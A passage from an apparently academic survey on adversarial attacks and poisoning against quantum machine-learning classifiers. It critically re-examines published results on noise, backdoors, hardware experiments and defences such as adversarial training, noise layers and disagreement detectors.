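Most of the attacks described so far ran on simulated circuits without errors. Real quantum computers make errors at every gate, which could weaken an attack by obscuring the small changes it relies on. The errors could also make the classifier so inaccurate that an attack can't lower its accuracy much further and therefore looks weak. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the classifier's accuracy without the attack under the same noise.

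### Noise as protection

Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, argued that noise can make a classifier provably robust. In their model, the noise replaces the state of all the qubits with a completely random one with probability p:

ρ → (1 − p)ρ + pI/d,

where I is the identity matrix and d the number of amplitudes. A completely random state stays random under any later gate, so it does not matter where in the circuit the noise occurs. With K classes, the noise changes the probability y_k of class k to

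ỹ_k = (1 − p)y_k + p/K.

All the probabilities move towards 1/K but keep their order, so the noisy circuit gives every input the same label as the noiseless one, provided the user can measure the probabilities exactly.

The robustness guarantee comes from differential privacy, a concept from data protection that limits how much an algorithm's output may change when its input changes slightly. Du and colleagues measure the change to the input by the trace distance τ, which for pure states is √(1 − F). In a two-class circuit, a change of at most τ multiplies or divides each class probability by at most

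e^ε = 1 + 2(1 − p)τ/p.

The input keeps its label if the probability of its class is more than e^(2ε) times that of the other class. More noise brings e^ε closer to 1, so the guarantee covers larger changes. It applies to changes to a test input, including universal and transferred perturbations, but not to tampering with the training data, which changes the classifier itself.

However, the guarantee does not show that noise stops any attack. The noisy and noiseless circuits give every input the same label, so an altered input that fools one also fools the other. Noise only lets this proof cover larger changes, and a simpler proof covers even larger ones without noise. It shows that if g is the gap between the two class probabilities in the noiseless circuit, no change with a trace distance below g/2 can alter the label. This is the fidelity guarantee from the section on proofs, expressed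 as a distance.

Du and colleagues illustrate their result with a simulated classifier for two species of iris. For one test flower, the noiseless circuit gives the correct class a probability of 58.9%, so g is about 0.18. The table compares the two guarantees for this flower.

| Guarantee | Largest change covered (trace distance) |
|---|---|
| From noise, p = 0.1 | 0.010 |
| From noise, p = 0.5 | 0.047 |
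| From noise, p = 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Without noise, g/2 | 0.089 |

The guarantee from noise never exceeds g/2, and the simulated attacks are consistent with this limit. At p = 0.5, an attack with τ = 0.2 reduced the probability of the correct class to 49.4% and changed the label. Reversing the noise formula gives 48.8% for the noiseless circuit, so that circuit would also have misclassified the altered input.

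Noise matters when the number of measurements is limited. It multiplies the gap by 1 − p, so the number of runs needed to see the gap grows as 1/(1 − p)², a hundredfold increase at p = 0.9. Users who want a label and attackers who measure gradients on the device both need these extra runs, but an attacker who computes the perturbation on a surrogate model avoids them.

Real devices also have errors that differ from the noise Du and colleagues assume. Amplitude damping, in which a qubit loses energy and decays towards |0⟩, pushes the outputs in one direction and can change labels. Hybrid models can fail even under the assumed noise, because the final classical layer adds a constant to each class score. Noise shrinks the measured averages but not these constants, so with enough noise the constants determine the outcome and every input gets the same label.

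### Flipped labels and broken baselines

This may have happened in the noisy tests by Nowmi and colleagues, whose models have such a final layer. They trained every model without noise and then tested it with depolarising noise at p = 0.01. The table shows the angle-encoded models trained on the full datasets, with the reported ratios converted to accuracies.

| Dataset and layers | Clean, no noise | Clean, with noise | Half the labels flipped, with noise | Reported ratio |
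|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 | 66.0% | 59.2% | 53% | 0.89 |
| Digits, 5 | 68.0% | 45.0% | 45% | 1.00 |
| Digits, 10 | 83.6% | 23.6% | 17% | 0.73 |
| Malware, 2 | 49.8% | 47.0% | 45% | 0.95 |
| Malware, 5 | 52.3% | 22.4% | 39% | 1.73 |
| Malware, 10 | 54.8% | 4.9% | 16% | 3.33 |

The ratio of 3.33 is high because the clean 10-layer malware model performed near chance under noise. It scored 4.9%, when random guessing among 23 families would give 4.3%, while the poisoned model scored about 16%, down from 50% without noise. The clean amplitude-encoded models scored about 10% on digits and 5% on malware under noise at every depth, so their ratios near 1 compare two models that both perform near chance.

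Nowmi and colleagues warn that ratios above 1 do not indicate robustness. They suggest that noise disrupts the signal the poisoning relies on, but in their experiments the poisoning was complete before any noise occurred, so noise could only affect the trained model.

Differences in training offer a better explanation. When Nowmi and colleagues trained the same 10-layer circuit on a smaller subset of the malware data, its clean accuracy fell only from 48.7% to 41.8% under the same noise. On digits, noise reduced the subset model's accuracy from 55.8% to 48.2% and that of the model trained on all the images from 83.6% to 23.6%. The circuit and the noise level were the same, so the learned parameters must account for much of the difference in noise tolerance.

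Early stopping, which only the poisoned models used, may have left them less dependent on fine differences between the measured averages. Retraining only the final classical layer under noise would show how much information about the class the averages still contained.

### Does noise strengthen or weaken QUID?

Kundu and Ghosh found that QUID, which gives each poisoned sample the label of the most distant class, did more damage under noise. With half the labels poisoned, noise lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 31.6% on digits and from 31.9% to 7.9% on clothing. It made random label flips only about two percentage points more harmful. Nowmi and colleagues, whose experiments differ from these in almost every respect, reached the opposite conclusion for amplitude encoding and describe noise as a natural defence.

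| | Kundu and Ghosh | Nowmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 4 qubits, angle encoding | 9 qubits, 2 to 50 layers, angle or amplitude encoding |
| Number of classes | 4 | 10 or 23 |
| Noise | Amplitude damping and depolarising, 5% after each gate | Depolarising, 1% |
| Noise during training | Yes | No |
| Clean accuracy on digits, without → with noise | 94.3% → 93.3% | Angle, 2 layers: 41.9% → 41.7%; amplitude, 2 layers: 45.5% → 18.1% |
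| Accuracy on digits after QUID, ratio 0.5, without → with noise | 43.9% → 31.6% | Angle, 2 layers: 9% → 11%; amplitude, 2 layers: 12% → 14% |

Converting the ratios to accuracies removes much of the disagreement. For the 2-layer amplitude-encoded model, adding noise raised relative accuracy under QUID from 0.26 to 0.78, but accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%, and guessing would give 10%. The ratio tripled because noise reduced the clean accuracy from 45.5% to 18.1%. On malware, the poisoned amplitude-encoded models scored about 4% under noise, which is no better than guessing. The attack success rates that Nowmi and colleagues report for these models at a ratio of 0.5 also rose under noise in four of six cases.

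The angle-encoded models allow a fairer test because they kept most of their clean accuracy under noise. At poison ratios of 0.3 and 0.5, QUID did about as much damage with noise as without it, or more. At 0.1, noise usually made the attack more damaging. The poisoned 2-layer digit model was 29% accurate without noise and 20% accurate with it, although noise hardly affected its clean accuracy. Neither study therefore shows that noise protects a classifier that still works.

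Noise may not strengthen QUID as much as Kundu and Ghosh report, because they also changed the training method. They used exact gradients for the noiseless runs and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), their standard method for noisy training, for the noisy runs. SPSA estimates the gradient by shifting all the parameters at once in random directions. The change of method can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell further, to 7.7% on digits and 1.3% on clothing, when they doubled the error rate to 10%.

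The poison ratio of 0.5 also exaggerates small effects, because the true label and the attacker's label can then be equally common, so a slight influence can change which one the model predicts. The effect of noise is smaller at 0.3. The table gives the loss compared with a clean model under the same conditions.

| Dataset | Points lost to QUID at 0.3, no noise | Points lost to QUID at 0.3, with noise |
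|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 | 11 |
| Clothing | 10 | 11 |
| Japanese characters | 8 | 7 |
| Letters | 17 | 23 |

These results come from the simplest of three circuits. In the most complex one, noise alone reduced clean accuracy on digits to 72.6%. QUID at a poison ratio of 0.3 reduced it further to 21.3%, but accuracy stayed at 20.9% at ratios of 0.5 and 0.7, while the simplest circuit fell to 1.0% at 0.7. Kundu and Ghosh conclude that QUID is less effective in the complex circuit because noise randomises its outputs. It would be more accurate to say that the complex circuit lost most of its accuracy at a lower poison ratio but was too noisy to learn the attacker's labels well.

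### Backdoors under noise

Nowmi and colleagues conclude that Huang and Zhang's proxy-model backdoor survives noise unless the noise overwhelms the circuit, because the trigger is stored in the trained parameters. They contrast this with QUID, but they trained both kinds of model before adding noise, so QUID's effects are also stored in the trained parameters.

The high success rates in shallow amplitude-encoded models support their conclusion, subject to the doubts already described about the noisy baseline. At the lowest poison ratio, noise raised the success rate against the 2-layer models from 57% to 72% on malware but lowered it from 97% to 28% on digits. The angle-encoded models are again more informative because they still classify clean inputs under noise.

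| Angle-encoded model | Training samples altered | Success rate, no noise | Success rate, with noise | Clean accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 1% | 10% | 91% | 49% |
| Digits, 2 layers | 5% | 98% | 96% | 44% |
| Digits, 10 layers | 5% | 79% | 60% | 40% |
| Malware, 2 layers | 2.2% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Malware, 5 layers | 2.2% | 64% | 50% | 47% |
| Malware, 10 layers | 2.2% | 63% | 4% | 42% |

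The backdoor mostly survived noise, except in the 10-layer malware model. There, the backdoor's success rate fell to chance even though the model kept an accuracy of 42%, so noise can disable a backdoor without overwhelming the circuit. In the 2-layer digit model with 1% of the samples altered, the backdoor seemed absent without noise but worked on 91% of inputs with noise.

Nowmi and colleagues suggest that noise spreads the predictions over the available classes, which gives the target class a larger share among 10 digits than among 23 malware families. That does not fit models whose clean accuracy hardly changed. Many triggered inputs may instead lie close to a boundary between the target class and another class. Noise that slightly shifts the outputs could then move nearly all of them to one side or the other. Running the missing clean-model control with and without noise would help test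 this.

On noise during training, Kundu and Ghosh argue that device noise hides the small input changes used in clean-label poisoning. They cite Du and colleagues as evidence that noise makes quantum models robust, but the theorem by Du and colleagues concerns test inputs, not training data. The backdoor experiments also don't show whether noise during training protects against poisoning, because the models learned the trigger without noise.

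### From noise models to devices

Kundu and Ghosh also tested QUID in a simulator, using noise models of two IBM quantum computers, Brisbane and Kyiv. On digits, the clean accuracy was 83.1%. With half the labels poisoned, it fell to 10.3% with the Brisbane model and 8.9% with the Kyiv model, while random label flips left it at 71.7% and 73.6%. A noise model usually gives each gate a fixed error rate, whereas on a real device the rates drift and operations on neighbouring qubits can disturb each other.

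The error rates in the other simulations were also high for good hardware. In *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured average errors of about 0.08% for single-qubit gates and 0.72% for two-qubit gates. Kundu and Ghosh assumed 5%, which is about 60 times the first figure and 7 times the second. Nowmi and colleagues assumed 1%, which is at the upper end of the range that Razavi-Far and colleagues give for present devices. These simulations' conclusions about failing circuits may therefore not apply to the best hardware.

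### Attacks on a ten-qubit device

Ren and colleagues describe their work as the first experimental demonstration of adversarial attacks on a quantum classifier. They used ten qubits of a 36-qubit superconducting processor and circuits up to 60 gate layers deep. One classifier distinguished medical images of hands from images of breasts, both reduced to 16×16 pixels. Preparing an amplitude-encoded state would have required too many gates, so they spread the 256 pixels over 26 layers of rotations and added a trainable angle to each pixel value.

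The researchers trained the circuit on the device itself, using gradients obtained from measurements. It reached 97% accuracy on 100 test images. They then computed a separate perturbation for each image on a classical computer, with full knowledge of the trained parameters, and ran the altered images on the device. The classifier mislabelled all of them, although the changes were almost invisible. A simulation of the circuit was evidently accurate enough to attack the physical version. Ren and colleagues note that this requires a high-quality processor, because stronger noise could make the simulation unreliable.

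They also attacked a second classifier, which had 150 parameters and took quantum data as input. It had to tell whether a system of ten interacting qubits was in a thermal phase, in which the system loses the pattern it started with, or a localised phase, in which it keeps it. This time, they optimised the perturbations on the device, applying three small rotations to each qubit before the system evolved. After the attack, the classifier mislabelled all the localised states and half of the thermal ones among the 20 states they display.

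The perturbations of the quantum data could be large as measured by fidelity with the original state, the usual measure. Each rotation could reach 0.5 radians, and because the effects on ten qubits multiply, the worst combination of such rotations would reduce the fidelity to about 7%. Ren and colleagues instead checked that the perturbed states kept the typical magnetisation pattern of their phase. This is a reasonable test of whether the true label still applies, but it does not limit how far the perturbed states are from the originals.

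Both attacks fitted each perturbation to one input and one known model. The experiments did not test universal perturbations, poisoning, or transfer from a different surrogate model. The only transfer they tested was from a simulated circuit to the physical version of the same circuit, where the perturbations still worked. The title of the 2026 intrusion-detection study uses "transferability" in this sense.

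Testing a universal perturbation on the image classifier would have taken only one additional circuit per test image. Each rotation angle is the sum of a pixel value and a trained parameter, so adding the same pattern to every image has the same effect as changing the parameters. Testing poisoning would take far more circuits, because the researchers would have to train a new model for every poison ratio. If each gradient takes two circuits per parameter and sample, one epoch of training requires about 10,000 circuits, each repeated many times.

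### A 20-qubit benchmark

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, used 20 qubits of a 72-qubit device. Their classifier had 181 trainable parameters and distinguished handwritten letters Q and T with 96% test accuracy. On a second task, it identified with 100% accuracy whether a 20-qubit state was excited. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) presents the same hardware benchmark as a test of its verification framework, so it is not independent evidence.

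Measuring a gradient for every pixel takes many circuit runs, so the researchers attacked only the pixels with the largest gradients. They averaged gradient magnitudes over 20 test images and kept the top 15% of pixels, which accounted for at least 90% of the total gradient magnitude. Every attack then applied FGSM only to this fixed set of pixels. This reduces the number of runs by a factor of almost seven and avoids weak gradients that are mostly noise.

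The mask is the same for all images, but the direction of change at each selected pixel depends on the image. The attacks are therefore white-box and fitted to one input and one model, like those of Ren and colleagues. Using one fixed set of directions with the mask would have made the attack universal. The experiments did not include universal perturbations, transfer between different models or poisoned training data.

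Hai-Feng Zhang and colleagues also measured how large a change the attack needed. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two classes, no change to the input can alter the label as long as the infidelity, 1 − F, stays below

½(√p₁ − √p₂)².

This limit is slightly stronger than the bound of g²/4 used earlier. On ten samples from each task, the attack crossed the decision boundary at an infidelity averaging 0.003 above this limit, so the researchers conclude that the attack is close to optimal.

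The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because it includes only the infidelity of the output qubit. When a qubit's outcome probabilities change from p₁ and p₂ to one half each, the smallest possible infidelity equals the expression above. The two values will therefore agree closely whenever the output qubit moves directly towards the boundary, even if the attack changed the 20-qubit input much more than necessary. The infidelity of the whole state can be far larger than that of one of its qubits.

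In the benchmark, the researchers also claim that noise makes quantum classifiers more robust than classical ones. Their score is 0.5 if an attack has no effect on the output and approaches 0 as the output becomes more sensitive. On the letters, the quantum classifier scored 0.0089, over 64 times the score of a classical network with a similar number of parameters. The score exaggerates the difference. If all images were equally sensitive, these scores would correspond to sensitivities of about 4.7 for the quantum classifier and 8.9 for the classical one, a ratio of less than two. The quantum model also received larger images, 15×15 pixels rather than 9×9.

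The researchers attribute the higher score to depolarising noise, which shrinks the output and therefore its response to an attack. But in their model of this noise, the output moves towards the decision boundary without crossing it, so every input keeps the label it would have had without noise. As in the analysis by Du and colleagues, the same altered inputs fool the classifier with or without noise, and the score improves because noise makes the classifier less confident.

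To check the role of noise, the researchers simulated smaller quantum and classical models without it and found no consistent difference between the two, with quantum models scoring 0.040 to 0.105 and classical ones 0.062 to 0.103. They compare these values with the hardware classifier's score of 0.33 after retraining on adversarial examples, and conclude that noise caused the advantage. Before that retraining, however, the hardware classifier scored only 0.0089, well below all the noiseless models. Because the simulated circuits had three qubits instead of 20 and used smaller images, these comparisons do not show whether noise helps or harms. A noiseless simulation of the 20-qubit circuit would isolate the effect of noise, and an ordinary computer could run it, since it needs only about a million amplitudes.

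## Tests of defences against universal and transferred perturbations

In an adaptive test of a defence, the attacker knows the defence and recomputes the attack against the defended model. For a transferred attack, this means building the same defence into the surrogate. A defence that withstands only attacks computed on the undefended model may have moved the classifier's weak points, and an attacker can search for the new ones. The experiments below used either transferred attacks or attacks fitted to one input and one model, and none tested a universal perturbation.

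### Adversarial training

Lu and colleagues introduced adversarial training to quantum classifiers in 2020. It looks for parameters Θ that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted change to each input:

min_Θ (1/N) Σ_i max_{U∈Δ} L(h(U|ψ_i⟩; Θ), y_i),

where Δ is the set of permitted changes. One training step has three parts:

1. The defender draws a random batch of input states |ψ_i⟩ with their labels y_i.
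2. The defender keeps the current parameters Θ_t fixed and uses BIM, with three steps of size 0.05, to find the change U_i that raises the loss most on each input.
3. The defender keeps the changes fixed and updates the parameters: Θ_{t+1} = Θ_t − η∇_Θ L(h(U_i|ψ_i⟩; Θ_t), y_i), averaged over the batch, with η = 0.005.

Lu and colleagues trained a 10-layer circuit on 20,000 images of digits and their altered copies. Its accuracy rose above 98% on both clean and altered test images. They recomputed the attack as the parameters changed, so the test was adaptive, but it covered only the attack method used in training. They warn that the circuit does less well against other methods.

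Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing adversarial robustness of quantum neural networks by adding noise layers*, used the same BIM settings and found a much smaller benefit from adversarial training, which raised a quantum convolutional network's accuracy under white-box attack from 17.0% to 45.3%. They trained on only 400 images, which may explain much of the difference. Georgiou, Thomas and Jose (2025), in *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers*, prove an upper bound on the extra error on new data that comes with adversarial training. The bound falls as 1/√m with m training samples, so it is about seven times larger for 400 images than for 20,000.

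Adversarial training did much better against transferred attacks. Huang and Zhang used BIM on classical surrogate networks to generate attacks on a circuit that told the digits 1 and 9 apart. Adversarial training raised the circuit's accuracy under attack from 66.8% to 96.0% when the surrogate was a convolutional network, and from 43.9% to 86.5% when it was a feedforward one.

West and colleagues found almost no such benefit on ten classes of digits or clothing. They trained 200-layer circuits on PGD examples with pixel changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Training made little difference to accuracy under attacks from a 500-layer circuit or from the classical convolutional network, whose attacks the ordinary circuit already resisted well.

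Adversarial training did help against attacks computed on the ordinary 200-layer circuit, although West and colleagues call even this difference negligible in one caption. They describe the test as white-box, but they computed the attack on the undefended circuit and applied it to the adversarially trained ones, so it is in effect a transferred attack. An ordinary 500-layer circuit also withstood these attacks better than the circuit they targeted, so part of the gain may come from the parameters merely being different. The right control would be a second 200-layer circuit, trained from a different random start without adversarial examples.

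Later work has extended adversarial training to hardware. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the 20-qubit benchmark, adversarial training shrank the input gradients and so made the classifier less sensitive to targeted changes. Their robustness score also rose, but as explained earlier, it rises even when a classifier merely becomes less confident. *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning* (2025) found only a few studies of adversarial training on quantum models and called for tests with more architectures, classes and attacks.

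### Hidden gradients

A defence can stop a gradient attack without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a two-class service rounds its probabilities to 0 or 1 before returning them. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded output, so the measured gradient is zero and FGSM cannot use it to choose a perturbation. But every altered image that fooled the classifier before the rounding still fools it. Researchers call this gradient masking. Noise can have a similar effect by making the measured gradient unreliable, and so can a circuit whose gradients are too small to measure.

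A transferred attack is a useful check because it needs no gradient from the defended model. A white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as much damage with a change of the same size. If the transferred attack does more damage, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, and the accuracy measured under it overstates how well the defence works. A transferred attack that does less damage is weaker evidence, because the surrogate model may have been poor.

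In *RobQuNNs*, El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) varied the entanglement in the four-qubit circuits of a quanvolutional network. They report that under white-box attack, the network was up to 60% more robust than a classical one, and the fully entangled circuit did best. Against transferred attacks, the quantum network had no advantage with any circuit.

Entanglement is also an unlikely cause of the white-box differences. In the circuits as the paper writes them, the entangling gates have the form exp(−iφZ_pZ_q) and come just before the measurement. These gates change only the phases of the amplitudes, which do not affect Z measurements. The fully entangled circuit therefore produces the same features as an unentangled circuit with the same rotation angles. The circuits were not trained, so differences in their fixed angles could explain why some did better.

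A weak attack, like a hidden gradient, can make a model look more robust than it is. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) compares gradient attacks on the classical input with a "quantum state perturbation" that adds uniform random noise to the encoding angles. The noise had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that changes to the quantum state are less effective than changes to the input. But the changes to the input were chosen with a gradient while the changes to the angles were random, and in an angle-encoded circuit an attacker can use a gradient to choose the changes to the angles too.

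### Noise layers

Huang and Zhang also added a layer of random rotations before each layer of the circuit. The angle for qubit i in layer ℓ is

θ = β_ℓ η_i, with η_i drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance σ² = 2π/25.

Training determines β_ℓ, the strength of the noise in each layer. Training on clean data alone shrinks every β_ℓ almost to zero because noise only raises the loss. Huang and Zhang therefore combined the noise with adversarial training, giving clean and altered images equal weight in the loss. *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise* (2022) derives a formal guarantee for random rotation noise, but the argument for the trained noise layers is empirical. The table shows the white-box results on the digits 1 and 9.

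| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.6% | 32.9% | 28.2% |
| Noise layers only | 98.9% | 31.3% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial examples only | 98.8% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| Both | 98.7% | 66.2% | 62.0% |

The noise that produces the last 20 points is small. After training with both, the largest β_ℓ is 0.0236, which gives a typical rotation of 0.012 radians, or 0.7 degrees. Together, the rotations over ten layers and eight qubits lower the fidelity of the state by about 0.001 on average. A change of that size can alter a label only if the gap between the two class probabilities is below about 0.06, by the robustness guarantee from the section on proofs.

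Yet Huang and Zhang found that robustness was much lower when they trained with the noise layers but switched them off for the test. If the trained noise was equally small in that experiment, switching it off could hardly have changed the circuit's predictions, but it could have changed the attacker's gradients. Estimating a gradient by running the circuit at two nearby inputs fails if the noise differs between the runs and changes the loss more than the small step between the inputs does. Huang and Zhang describe disrupting such estimates as one purpose of the noise.

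They say that the attacker knows about the randomisation, but they describe an ordinary three-step BIM attack that doesn't average gradients over several noise draws. A white-box attacker could also skip the averaging and compute the attack on the same circuit with the noise switched off. The noisy circuit gives nearly the same predictions, so most of those altered images should fool it too.

Under transferred BIM attacks, the circuit with noise layers was 97.6% accurate when the attacks were generated on the convolutional surrogate and 92.2% when they were generated on the feedforward one. Both figures are well above the 62.0% under white-box attack, so this comparison shows no sign of gradient masking. But the surrogates were undefended classical networks, which are much weaker surrogates than the noise-free circuit. Adversarial training alone achieved 96.0% and 86.5%, so the noise added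 1.6 and 5.7 points respectively.

### Randomised encodings

In *Enhancing quantum adversarial robustness by randomized encodings*, Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) deliberately hide the gradient with the secret scrambling described in the section on proofs. The sender draws the scrambling unitary E from a codebook shared with the receiver. The attacker knows the classifier and can alter the state in transit, but does not know E.

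For an attack made of rotation gates exp(−iθA), Gong and colleagues prove that the gradient averages zero over the codebook and that its variance is at most

2Tr(A²)·Tr(ρH²) / (d² − 1),

where H describes the classifier and its measurement. If A is a Pauli matrix on one qubit and the measurement gives ±1, this is about 2/d. The typical gradient is then at most 0.09 for 8 qubits, 0.01 for 14 and 0.00000004 for 50. Measuring a gradient of 0.01 takes roughly ten thousand runs, so the protection is modest at the sizes that researchers have simulated.

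Gong and colleagues argue that the gradient shrinks as 1/d, faster than the perturbation needed to fool a classifier on random states, which shrinks as 1/√d. For ordinary gates, however, Tr(A²) grows in proportion to d, so the bound on the gradient shrinks only as 1/√d, the same rate as the perturbation.

The scheme has a more direct effect on universal unitary perturbations. If the sender draws a new E for every run, a fixed change U reaches the classifier as E†UE, which differs each time. Averaged over a suitable codebook, this is exactly depolarising noise on the whole state:

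ρ → (1 − q)ρ + qI/d, with 1 − q = (|Tr U|² − 1)/(d² − 1).

Rotating each of eight qubits by 0.18 radians, as in the universal attacks discussed earlier, gives q ≈ 0.06. As the previous section explained, such noise keeps the order of the class probabilities, so the attack changes no labels if the receiver averages over enough runs. This result requires E to stay secret. Gong and colleagues note that an attacker who learns E before altering the state can decode the state and perturb it as before.

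The scheme also does not stop someone who alters the image before encoding, so *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise* (2023) left it out of its comparison. In simulations with 4 to 14 qubits, Gong and colleagues confirmed that the gradients shrink, but they did not run an attack to see how many inputs it would fool.

### Smaller encoding weights

Wendlinger and colleagues tested a defence for the re-upload circuit. To keep its trainable encoding weights small, they added a penalty to the training loss:

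L_total = L + λ Σ_j ‖w_j‖²‖H_j‖²,

where w_j holds the weights of encoding gate j and H_j is the matrix that generates its rotation. The penalty lowers the circuit's Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input.

| Training | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | 73.1 | 18.2 | 13.5 |
| 100 epochs | 106.3 | 19.8 | 11.8 |

Wendlinger and colleagues found that the regularised circuits kept a higher accuracy than the unregularised ones against PGD attacks transferred from the classical Fourier network. They show the size of the gain only in a chart. The gain cannot be due to the circuit hiding its gradients, because the attack did not use them.

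The bound guarantees nothing at the strength tested. Changing each of 256 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.6, so the bound allows a measured average to change by about 22 (13.5 × 1.6), but it can never change by more than 2. The evidence that the defence helps is therefore experimental and comes from one surrogate. Attacks computed on the regularised circuits also fooled the Fourier network more often, which suggests that the penalty makes the two models' features more similar. An attacker could exploit this by training a Fourier network with a similar penalty. The defence cannot be applied to amplitude-encoded circuits, because they have no encoding weights to penalise.

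### Flagging disagreement between two networks

West and colleagues propose running a classical and a quantum network on the same input and raising an alarm if their labels differ, because they found that attacks computed on classical networks mostly fail on the quantum classifier. They describe the proposal as conceptual. They tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images of clothing, using attacks of various types and strengths.

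| Pair of networks | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network and 500-layer circuit | 736 | 227 |
| ResNet18 and 500-layer circuit | 795 | 234 |

Most of the false alarms are unavoidable with these networks. The convolutional network classified 93.2% of clean images correctly and the circuit 74.0%, so exactly one of them must be right on at least 19.2% of the images, and they disagree on all of those. To keep false alarms below 1%, the two accuracies would have to be within one percentage point of each other, and the networks would have to make nearly all their mistakes on the same images.

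The consequences are worse when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacked and that the first pair's rates apply.

| | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 74 | 2,247 |
| Passed | 26 | 7,653 |

Only 74 of the 2,321 alarms, or 3.2%, would be attacks. Checking every alarm would mean examining almost a quarter of the traffic and still missing 26 attacks. Some of those 26 would be harmless because both networks would still give the right label. West and colleagues do not separate these cases from images that both networks gave the same wrong label.

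An adaptive attacker would aim for the second group, and West and colleagues had already found a way to reach it. Attacks computed on their 200-layer circuit fooled both classical networks and, less often, the 500-layer circuit. If such an attack led both networks to the same wrong label on 60 of the 100 attacked inputs, the detector could flag at most 40, and it would still raise the 2,247 false alarms. The attacker could also use the mixed set of surrogates suggested earlier and aim them all at the same wrong label. A fair test of the detector would measure how often this succeeds.

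### Cleaning the input

Some recent defences try to remove the perturbation before classification. In *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders*, Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) pass each input through a quantum autoencoder, a circuit that compresses a state and then reconstructs it. The compression should discard details that do not fit the autoencoder's training data. A confidence score flags inputs that the autoencoder cannot repair. The method needs no adversarial examples for training, and they report up to 68% better accuracy under attack than earlier defences.

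That figure is the largest improvement they found, and it does not measure how well the method works against an attacker who treats the autoencoder and the classifier as one model and looks for a change that survives compression. The perturbations that added sleeves to T-shirts in West and colleagues' experiments look like good candidates, because sleeves are a normal feature of the training images.

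*Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025) uses a classical autoencoder and describes a significant gap between theory and reliable defences in practice. *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) demonstrates a new, more robust classifier design on hardware, but also says that no universal solution exists.

### The tests compared

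The first seven rows of the table cover transferred attacks and the detector's mixed set. The remaining rows cover attacks fitted to one input and one model. Where the result shows two accuracies, the first was measured without the defence.

| Defence | Attack tested | Access | Result | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Huang and Zhang | BIM from two classical networks | Training data | 66.8% → 96.0%; 43.9% → 86.5% | No |
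| Adversarial training, West and colleagues | PGD from a classical network or a 500-layer circuit | Training data | Little change | No |
| Adversarial training, West and colleagues | PGD from the undefended 200-layer circuit | Full, but of the undefended version | Partial recovery | No |
| Noise layers with adversarial training, Huang and Zhang | BIM from two classical networks | Training data | 66.8% → 97.6%; 43.9% → 92.2% | No |
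| Smaller encoding weights, Wendlinger and colleagues | PGD from the Fourier network | Training data | Higher accuracy | No |
| More entanglement, El Maouaki and colleagues | Gradient attacks from a classical network | Training data | No gain | No |
| Disagreement detector, West and colleagues | Mixed types and strengths | Varies | 74% to 80% flagged, 23% false alarms | No |
| Adversarial training, Lu and colleagues | BIM | White-box | Above 98% after training | Same method as in training |
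| Adversarial training, Huang and Zhang | BIM | White-box | 17.0% → 45.3% | Same method as in training |
| Noise layers with adversarial training, Huang and Zhang | BIM | White-box | 28.2% → 62.0% | Partly: no averaging over noise described |
| Randomised encodings, Gong and colleagues | None; gradients measured | Classifier known, encoder secret | Gradients shrink with size | No attack run |

### Defending against universal perturbations

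A classifier that withstood every permitted change to every input would also withstand every universal perturbation of the same size, because a universal perturbation applies one such change to all inputs. Adversarial training only approximates this robustness, and it may not protect against changes larger than those used in training. On a four-class classifier, targeted attacks with the BIM settings that Lu and colleagues used for training kept an average fidelity of about 0.94, whereas Gong and Deng's universal perturbation for digits lowered fidelity to 0.78. Huang and Zhang found that robustness fell sharply once the attack exceeded the strength used in training, so a defence's success at a fidelity of 0.94 is weak evidence of success at 0.78. West and colleagues trained with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the limit in the additive universal attack that Anil and colleagues illustrate, but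 they did not test a universal perturbation.

*Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* (2026) uses many-body physics to give theoretical guarantees that, in certain scenarios, quantum classifiers are robust against attackers with only classical tools. El Maouaki and colleagues cite related work in which sufficiently chaotic circuits resist universal attacks.

Reusing one perturbation across inputs saves the attacker computation but may also make the attack easy to detect. If an attacker adds the same pattern to most inputs, their average shifts by about that pattern. With 1,000 images and a typical pixel variation of 0.3, the average of each pixel is accurate to about 0.01, while Anil and colleagues' attack allows changes of up to 0.30. A defender could compare the average with that of the training data and subtract the difference. This defence would fail if the attacker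 altered only a few inputs or if the mix of classes changed, and rescaling under amplitude encoding would blur the pattern. An adaptive attacker could also rotate among several perturbations whose average is close to zero, but would have to compute more of them.

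## Tests of defences against poisoned training data

Poisoned data does harm only after a model is trained on it, so a defender has more chances to act than against an evasion attack. The defender can limit the influence of each sample, find and remove suspicious samples, or try to repair the trained model. Most of the experiments below used attacks that did not try to get around the defence, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

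### Medians in place of means

In *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries*, Wiebe and Kumar assume that the learner reads its training data from a quantum memory. Given an index j, the memory returns the training vector v_j:

|j⟩|0⟩ → |j⟩|v_j⟩.

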